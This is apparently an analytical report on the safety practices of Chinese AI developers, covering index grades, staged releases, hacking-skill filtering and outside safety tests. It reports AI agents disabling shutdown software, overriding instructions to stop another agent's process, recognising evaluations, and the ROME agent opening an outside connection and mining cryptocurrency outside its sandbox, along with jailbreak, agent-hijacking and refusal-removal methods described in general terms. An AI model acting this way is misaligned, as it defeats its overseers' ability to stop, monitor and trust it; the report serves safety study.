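The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six fields. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, then gave letter grades in the fields they knew, judging each company against fixed standards rather than against the other companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each field, then averaged the six fields into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

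| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | F |
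| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing. Neither they nor Mistral had published a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, which covers models' safety benchmark scores and companies' handling of real incidents. Both beat Meta and xAI, and reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. The two companies got some of their best grades in this category, where outsiders could test the models, and their worst in categories where the experts had to rely on what companies publish.

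DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed the same. These changes are too small to show that safety got worse at either company, and the institute also added an expert and two indicators between the two editions, one on companies' response to major incidents and one on military use. xAI also fell from D to F, and OpenAI fell slightly.

In the winter edition, the institute thought that rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The summer edition attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership, and describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity"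 towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. This fits the defenders' claim that Chinese rules have an effect, but suggests that companies do little beyond what the rules require.

The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. None of the nine companies scored above C+, and the three that failed came from three different continents. None had run controlled experiments on whether its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

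Still, the gap between the leaders and the Chinese companies is large. Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 2.01, and Z.ai, the best of the Chinese companies, scored 0.88, a difference of more than a full letter grade. On this index, the whole industry lags, but Chinese developers lag further than the leading American ones.

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the experts knew less about them. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. The index also leaves out six of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, and its evidence ends before Chinese developers began withholding hacking abilities in August.

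### Promises, safety teams and DeepSeek's results for R1

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024 promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about them. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that they have done little to become more open. It is much harder to check from outside whether they have tested their models as promised.

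At the 2024 Seoul summit, Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and its investor prospectus says no other Chinese AI company did so. Signatories had until February 2025 to act on them. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that an independent tracker found no evidence that Z.ai had done so in any of the five areas it followed.

Z.ai and Alibaba both have dedicated safety teams, and the index's experts raised their grades slightly for this. Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which handles the model, and the group's security team. Having a safety team suggests that a company tests its models, but it doesn't show what the company tests for or whether the team could delay a launch.

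In July 2026 Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company planned to commit about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. That is nearly 14 times the annual revenue that Fortune reported in April. Z.ai had just raised about $4 billion by selling shares, so it could afford some of this. But the letter described only a plan, and Tang was also justifying expensive long-term research to investors after a volatile week for the share price. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers.

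DeepSeek has published detailed safety results at least once, in the supporting material for its peer-reviewed article on R1. The article appeared in Nature in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. Lingua Sinica found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" had dealt with the problem. Lingua Sinica doubted this because its own jailbreaks had worked on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running.

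V3.2's system card, published three months later, contained nothing similar. One possible reason is that a journal can require safety information before it accepts an article, while nobody required it for V3.2. DeepSeek chose not to report such tests for V3.2, since its work on R1 shows that it could run and publish them.

### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Chinese developers became more cautious about hacking risks in the second half of 2026. Z.ai was the first, with a staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer explicitly staging a release for safety reasons.

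Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Subscribers to its coding products could use the model immediately. Selected security partners would then test it under controlled conditions before other companies could connect their own software to Z.ai's hosted version. Z.ai would publish the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations and test attacks.

On its own servers, Z.ai added a filter and a program that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of a cyberattack. For copies that people run elsewhere, it relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with defence and education. It wanted the extra time to find out how well that training worked.

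Z.ai also used the model to help defenders. It said GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 flaws in real software, and it published a list showing which of them it had reported to the software's maintainers. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans open-source projects for more flaws. This defensive work is probably the most useful part of the plan, because a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who later downloads the model. But two weeks is a short time to repair 2,500 flaws, especially in projects that volunteers maintain.

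Inferential Gap criticized Z.ai for setting the weights' release date in advance instead of letting the test results decide, and for not saying whether it would test the model after deliberately removing its refusals. Researchers have shown that removing refusals takes fairly few resources and no retraining, by finding and suppressing the patterns inside a model that are associated with refusing. If Z.ai tested only the unmodified model, it would learn how GLM-5.3 behaves for honest users without learning what a criminal could do with it.

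Z.ai's caution was justified. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a meaningful threshold in their hacking test, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Z.ai's two-week wait delayed the spread of that ability but did not reduce it.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking material from its training data and from the practice tasks on which it learns by trial and error, while keeping its general programming skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of AI hacking ability, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports.

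Moonshot then used an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the restrictions. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The model that Moonshot released is therefore much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Without the restrictions, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points. The restrictions reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Their effect looks somewhat larger in terms of odds. The odds of success were about 9.5 to 1 for the unrestricted version, 4.3 to 1 for K3.1 Pro and 0.5 to 1 for K3. So the restrictions more than halved the odds, but K3.1 Pro's were still almost nine times K3's.

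Moonshot may have been unable to remove more because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test a repair has much of what it needs to exploit the mistake. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro also shares a base with K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3's original training data very likely included hacking material, and filtering the later stages would not have erased what the model learned from it.

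An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower, but a modest drop in the success rate is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

Removing the material is still harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Someone who wants to restore an ability the model never learned has to collect examples and train the model on them, which takes more skill, money and computing power. This probably deters amateurs more than well-funded groups. Ding and Anderson report that Li Xiaojian, founder of the Beijing safety firm Fangcun AI, called the method a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

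The restrictions also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old or neglected software, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws will be less able to show which ones are dangerous.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it announced on 4 November. It filtered out material from the training data on writing attacks, taking programs apart to see how they work, and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. It kept defensive material, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent promised to publish the weights along with a system card focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. It later published results for Hy4, including the biology score mentioned earlier. SemiAnalysis found this kind of disclosure for few releases before September.

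However, Tencent had already released the weights of a preview of Hy4 by the end of September, as Willison noted at the time. If Tencent trained the preview without the filter, anyone who wanted the unfiltered abilities could have kept a copy.

Companies had several reasons to hold back. The commerce ministry proposed its export ban on hacking tools about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Filtering the data and retraining a model of that size must take longer than a week, so Moonshot probably started before the proposal was public, though it may have had advance notice. Z.ai's staged release came two months earlier. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a reason unrelated to regulation, saying in November that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would become strong enough to do real harm.

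### Whether silence means no testing

Chinese developers run some tests whose results they don't publish. Moonshot could report the effect of its restrictions only because it had an internal hacking test and a second version of the model to compare. The results it chose to release came without a full technical report. Maier called them unusually frank for a launch announcement, but noted that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out.

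The state runs private tests as well. The Cyberspace Administration of China has made companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Officials ask the model questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi, and examine its training data and the company's safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the process took months. Developers of registered products have therefore had to do a lot of testing, though apparently mostly for political content.

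These reviews probably don't cover every model separately. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counts 66 generative AI tools registered by Alibaba, more than by any other company, and three by DeepSeek. Both companies have released many more models than they registered, so one registration may well cover several versions, and some open models may never have been reviewed individually.

CAICT, the state think tank, tests for some of the more serious dangers. Its safety benchmark has included questions that test models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But its May 2025 benchmark update gave results only for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and left out the results of its tests for other dangers.

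At least in mid-2025, China had no close equivalent of the British and American government bodies that test AI models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. The shortage of advanced chips may also limit testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the work it hinders, along with training and serving models. A company that had to turn away paying customers, as Moonshot did in July, would have been tempted to use little of its computing power for tests that nobody required.

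Indirect evidence also suggests that DeepSeek does safety work it doesn't publicise. Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaved better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Models don't reliably become safer just by becoming more capable, so DeepSeek probably measured some of the unsafe behaviours and trained against them.

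The large Chinese developers therefore probably test all their main products for political and other harmful content, and at least Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent probably now test their best models for hacking. There is much less evidence of private tests for biological weapons or loss of control. If companies ran these tests regularly, more evidence of them would probably have appeared by now in technical papers, job advertisements or system cards like Hy4's.

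Companies also have a reason to withhold bad results. DeepSeek published its poor jailbreak figures for R1, and Lingua Sinica used them to argue that China can't be trusted to lead on AI safety. Rivals that published nothing gave critics no such figures to quote. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the published results probably make Chinese models look safer, on average, than they are. The same is true of American models whose developers choose which tests to report.

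## What independent safety tests of Chinese models found

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most public evidence about their models' behaviour comes from outside testers. Since mid-2025 these have included the US government, two Chinese state-backed institutions and two private Chinese organisations. In 2025, DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the leading US models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, tested in mid-2026, was less vulnerable to both than other open Chinese models, but still answered many more sensitive biology questions than US models did. There is much less evidence that Chinese and US models differ in behaviour related to loss of control, such as deceiving users or interfering with a shutdown.

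### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the results of CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

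In the hijacking test, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

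A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, so the absolute rates matter too. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the one-time codes that confirm a login, in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who sent five malicious emails would have a 90% chance of getting a code from R1 and an 18% chance of getting one from a US model. With 20 emails, the chance against the US model would rise to 56%. Although R1 was much worse, the US models were also unsafe to connect to an inbox that strangers can write to.

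When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

Part of the gap may come from how CAISI ran the models. Ticong reports that CAISI ran them from downloaded weights on local machines rather than through the developers' services. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI must have reached those two over the internet, where the companies' filters may have blocked some requests. DeepSeek's figures therefore apply to a company that downloads a model and adds no protection of its own.

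Missing filters probably don't explain most of the difference, though, because Lingua Sinica's jailbreaks of R1 also worked on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek's own figures also showed its model resisting jailbreaks less well than comparable models, but by a smaller margin than in CAISI's tests.

The most useful comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model. NIST gives one average for the US models, but Ticong puts their compliance with jailbroken requests at 5% to 12%. If gpt-oss was among the models in that range, then an open-weight model can resist simple jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, and openness does not explain DeepSeek's weakness.

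The announcement was openly political. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did. The political context is a reason to be careful about CAISI's choice of tests and models, and about the word "security", which the announcement uses for both hijacked agents and Chinese influence. But it doesn't justify dismissing the jailbreak result, which DeepSeek's own data also support.

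Further training might fix much of the weakness. Huawei and Zhejiang University modified R1 to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that claim is roughly right, DeepSeek could have made R1 much safer and still released its weights.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

Chinese state testers also found weak safeguards. In July 2025, the state think tank CAICT tested 15 open coding models. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

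The tests covered misuse and ordinary malfunctions, such as faulty code. AI Safety in China reports that in the misuse tests, people without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced prompt attacks. They resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

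It is hard to judge from these figures how dangerous the models are. "Attack code" can mean anything from a script that floods a website with requests to a program that exploits an unknown flaw in a bank's software. CAICT also had no comparison group of non-experts using a search engine, who might have found some of the same code online. All 15 models were Chinese, so the results can't show whether US models would have done better.

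Most of the published results are anonymous, as with CAICT's tests of agents, which spares developers embarrassment that might push them to improve. CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack, but did not name the model. One exception is a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, which found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss such material.

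CAICT observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent. It has since moved closer to the foreign approach. In February 2026 it released a second version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. If registration is voluntary, companies with the weakest safeguards have good reason not to register.

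### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and foreign models and tracks them over time. When it started in late 2025, it covered 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure skills that could contribute to harm, such as exploiting software flaws or correcting a laboratory procedure. Safety tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for models with high capability scores and low safety scores.

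A simplified index, which is not Concordia's own formula, shows how this works:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

A model with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 60 would have a risk of 20. If the next version had a capability of 75 and the same safety score, its risk would be 30, a rise of 50%. To keep the risk at 20, the developer would have to raise the safety score to about 73. This example illustrates the critics' argument that risk grows when a model becomes more capable and its safeguards stay the same.

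In the year before Concordia's first report, reasoning models such as R1 scored much higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Over that year, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

These figures track record highs, so they can only rise or stay level, and one reckless developer can raise them even if every other company's models become safer. They also don't show that Chinese models caused the increase. The sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk that Concordia singled out was in Grok, from the American company xAI.

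The results show a gap between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and everyone else more than one between the United States and China. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. Cyber, biological and chemical risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell, while biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. When Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

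The models were generally poor at refusing harmful biology questions. On one set, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On another set, 40% refused more than 80% of the time. The difference shows how much a model's safety score can depend on the questions testers choose.

Concordia's capability scores have similar problems. The highest score it reported on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, was 40, while CAISI measured more than 70% for GPT-5 at about the same time. Different agent software or a different number of attempts could easily produce such a gap. An index built on the lower scores may still rank models correctly, but it would understate what a determined attacker could get from them.

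Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*). One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach a model to refuse them, but it is harder to write training examples for every way an agent might evade its operator's control during a long task.

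Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% increases in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, but some of the jump may come from version 2.0 itself, if it introduced harder tests or different scoring, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

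### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

An index doesn't show when a developer should stop, so Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia, set two lines for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable level of risk. Under this framework, developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If the model falls between the lines, they should strengthen its protections and control who uses it. If it is above the red line, they should suspend its development or release.

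The laboratory's first assessment, in July 2025, covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. None of the recent frontier models it tested crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception and self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

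These verdicts depend heavily on where the laboratory drew its red lines. A stricter tester could conclude from the same results that a model had crossed one. The uncertainty about biology is probably the most important result, because it means testers could not show that the models were safe enough for routine release.

The finding on cyberattacks was reasonable for 2025. Later that year, researchers from the laboratory and other Chinese institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks that includes networks with several machines and real defences. The models solved some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice. That conclusion is out of date, at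 least for poorly defended networks, because Kimi K3 completed an attack on a whole simulated company network in the joint UK–US assessment of July 2026.

The laboratory's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered five of the original dangers in more difficult scenarios and proposed ways to reduce them. It did not cover biological and chemical weapons, so it left unresolved the question that the first assessment had not settled.

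Both reports follow what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a developer should move along the diagonal. The angle isn't literal, because it depends on the units chosen for each axis. But the principle shows that a leading state-backed laboratory accepts the critics' standard that safety should keep pace with capability, even though nothing obliges a Chinese company to follow that standard.

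### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 in 2026

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the best evidence of improvement since the DeepSeek report. It is also clearer about how CAISI ran the models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without extra safeguards. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, it used the public versions of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the developers' filters switched on. CAISI warns that the Chinese models might have performed differently on their developers' own services.

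In the hijacking test, agents worked with simulated emails, calendars and documents in which CAISI had planted malicious instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each model and type of task. None succeeded against GLM-5.2.

A perfect score against known attacks is limited evidence that a model is secure, because a developer can train a model to recognise them. CAISI had noted in its earlier guidance on hijacking tests that a new model may resist old attacks but have other weaknesses that a real attacker would look for. It therefore also used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks for the particular model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed US models. CAISI ran this harder test on only one malicious task, delivered in one way, so the results are much better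 evidence of the models' ranking than of the size of the differences between them.

GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This looks like a large improvement on R1-0528, which complied with 94% of the requests in its test. The two tests used different requests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

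GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how openly the user stated a bad purpose. It never refused in ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a known software flaw without mentioning a criminal aim. Security professionals do this work legitimately, and a model that always refused would be of little use to them, but criminals can get the same help by leaving out their reasons. The developer of a closed model can reserve such work for approved customers, but Z.ai can't once the weights are public.

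GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how detailed the answer was, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless to someone trying to make a weapon. Public jailbreaks did not help much on these questions and often made the answers less detailed.

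The lag in capability probably can't explain the biology gap, because one of the US models, Opus 4.6, was four months older than GLM-5.2 and about equally good at hacking. The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run outside their models are a more likely explanation.

All these results also make open models look safer than they are, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals. CAISI tested the GLM-5.2 weights as Z.ai released them and did not try to remove the refusals, so it describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

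### Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash, the DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. The tests focused on whether an agent running on the model would go beyond its user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people, rather than on jailbreaks.

V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. But when warned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory during a long task, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent. According to The Straits Times, the researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the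 job can still override caution".

The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model usually treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. A model that put staying on above everything else would probably have disobeyed the second instruction too. Operators can therefore reduce the problem by saying clearly that shutdown takes priority. That isn't enough on its own, because at a rate of 2%, about 20 agents in 1,000 such situations would still disable the off switch. The memory test also shows that the model sometimes ignores a clear instruction when its work has stalled. A safer design would put the shutdown control somewhere the agent can't reach.

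Fangcun describes itself as independent, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. It said DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing power or special access. It used DeepSeek's public service, so its results, unlike CAISI's, reflect any protections DeepSeek applies there. The tests began on 4 October, nearly two weeks before DeepSeek released this version of V4.1 Flash, so the first runs were presumably on the older models used for comparison.

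The published results show that DeepSeek has made progress but still has a problem. They compare V4.1 Flash only with earlier DeepSeek models, so they don't show whether a US model would disable its shutdown software more or less often.

### When a model recognises a test

Fangcun also cautioned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A model may recognise a test scenario because the company in it has no history, the emails are all about one dilemma, or a password is placed where it would tempt the model. Models also learn from large amounts of text about AI safety, including descriptions of well-known tests.

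This makes the results hard to apply to normal use. If V4.1 Flash recognised half of the shutdown tests and always behaved well in those, the whole 39% would come from the other half, and the true rate in situations that seemed real would be 78%. The true rate could also be much lower than 39% if the model treated recognised tests as stories and played a rebellious AI. These are extreme cases, but the published figure doesn't rule out either.

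Test detection may also distort comparisons between versions. A more capable model is probably better at recognizing tests, so a newer version may appear safer partly because it detects them more often. This could partly explain Fangcun's finding that V4.1 Flash was safer than its predecessors. It could also partly explain Concordia's finding that safeguards against misuse have improved, although it is harder to see why a model would refuse a request for weapons instructions only in a test.

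The possibility that models recognize tests casts much less doubt on the worst jailbreak results. A model that gives detailed help with malware after a jailbreak has shown that it will give such help, whether or not it recognized the test. A refusal is more ambiguous, because the model might comply if the same request came in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real documents. They can also check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare the runs where it does with the runs where it doesn't. These methods help only partly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. All the organisations discussed here face this problem, and it affects US models as much as Chinese ones.

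### National differences and shared weaknesses

Weak resistance to jailbreaks is the best-documented shortcoming of Chinese models, but it varies a lot between companies and has become less severe in at least one of them. DeepSeek's own figures showed Alibaba's model resisting jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's. A year later, GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models. A model's developer and release date are therefore better guides to its jailbreak resistance than its country of origin.

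The difference in biology is more worrying because CAISI found it even in the best-safeguarded Chinese model it tested. Part of the gap probably comes from the filters around closed US models. Open weights from any country are released without such filters, so better refusal training in China would narrow the gap but not close it.

Chinese and non-Chinese models are both vulnerable to agent hijacking, but Chinese models have been more vulnerable. The security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI, which analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so this result shows that no model was immune, but not how much the models differed in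 safety.

Dishonesty is also common across the industry. In Concordia's first report, only four models scored above 80 on a test of whether models say what they believe to be true, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misreport what it has done or can do.

Nobody has published a large set of tests that compares current Chinese and US agents under the same conditions for loss of control more generally. Fangcun's results show that a widely used Chinese model sometimes interferes with its own shutdown, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. On present evidence, Chinese developers have a serious loss-of-control problem, and there is no good reason to think their American rivals have solved it.

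## Disclosed incidents and the rules on reporting them

The best-documented cases of Chinese AI agents exceeding their limits happened during training. These cases are harder to dismiss than staged tests, which a model may have recognised as tests. But the developers were usually the only witnesses, and they chose what to publish. No developer has reported harm to anyone outside its own company.

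### ROME's outside connections and cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open agent for programming and similar computer work. Its developers trained it on Alibaba's cloud, starting from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. ROME was not a frontier model. The developers compared it mainly with models of similar size, and it solved 57% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, the test of repairing real software faults.

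ROME's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with attempts in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic.

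In the most serious case, ROME opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone there remote access to the machine. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop one opened from inside. ROME also used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a task or needed to complete one.

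The mining diverted computing power from training and made training more expensive, and the team worried about legal and reputational consequences. In response, it sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into harmful actions, breaches of operators' limits, and dishonesty or concealment. It then planted traps in ordinary tasks. In one, changing a protected system file might look like the quickest way for an agent to finish editing code. The team produced demonstrations of agents avoiding such traps, for use in later training. Its account of the incident doesn't mention tighter network restrictions, which would have been a more dependable fix because they work regardless of what the agent has learned.

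The repeated match between the traffic and the agent's actions is good evidence that ROME caused the violations. But the team gives no date, doesn't say how much computing power the mining used or who controlled the outside address, and doesn't publish the logs. It is also unclear why a programming agent would mine cryptocurrency when this didn't improve its score. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of learning to use tools, which does little to explain it. ROME may instead have downloaded and run somebody else's malicious code, since criminals often hide mining programs in software packages. The logs would still show the agent starting the process, and the team doesn't report ruling this out. If this is what happened, the incident would be evidence that ROME ran code without adequate checks, not that it tended to acquire resources.

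It is also unclear whether ROME broke out of a secure sandbox. The team's sandbox system was designed to restrict outgoing traffic. The team writes that ROME acted outside the intended sandbox, but doesn't explain whether ROME got around the restrictions or whether they were missing or misconfigured. The incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the team couldn't stop the training runs. For a while, though, the team didn't know what was causing the violations.

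### DeepSeek's agents and their search for leaked answers

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) contains the most detailed Chinese account of misbehaving agents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the last of its more than 100 listed authors. DSec runs the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train and test agents. One DSec unit handles about 3 million sandboxes a day, and DeepSeek has several units. At that scale, a problem that occurs in one sandbox in a million happens about three times a day in each unit.

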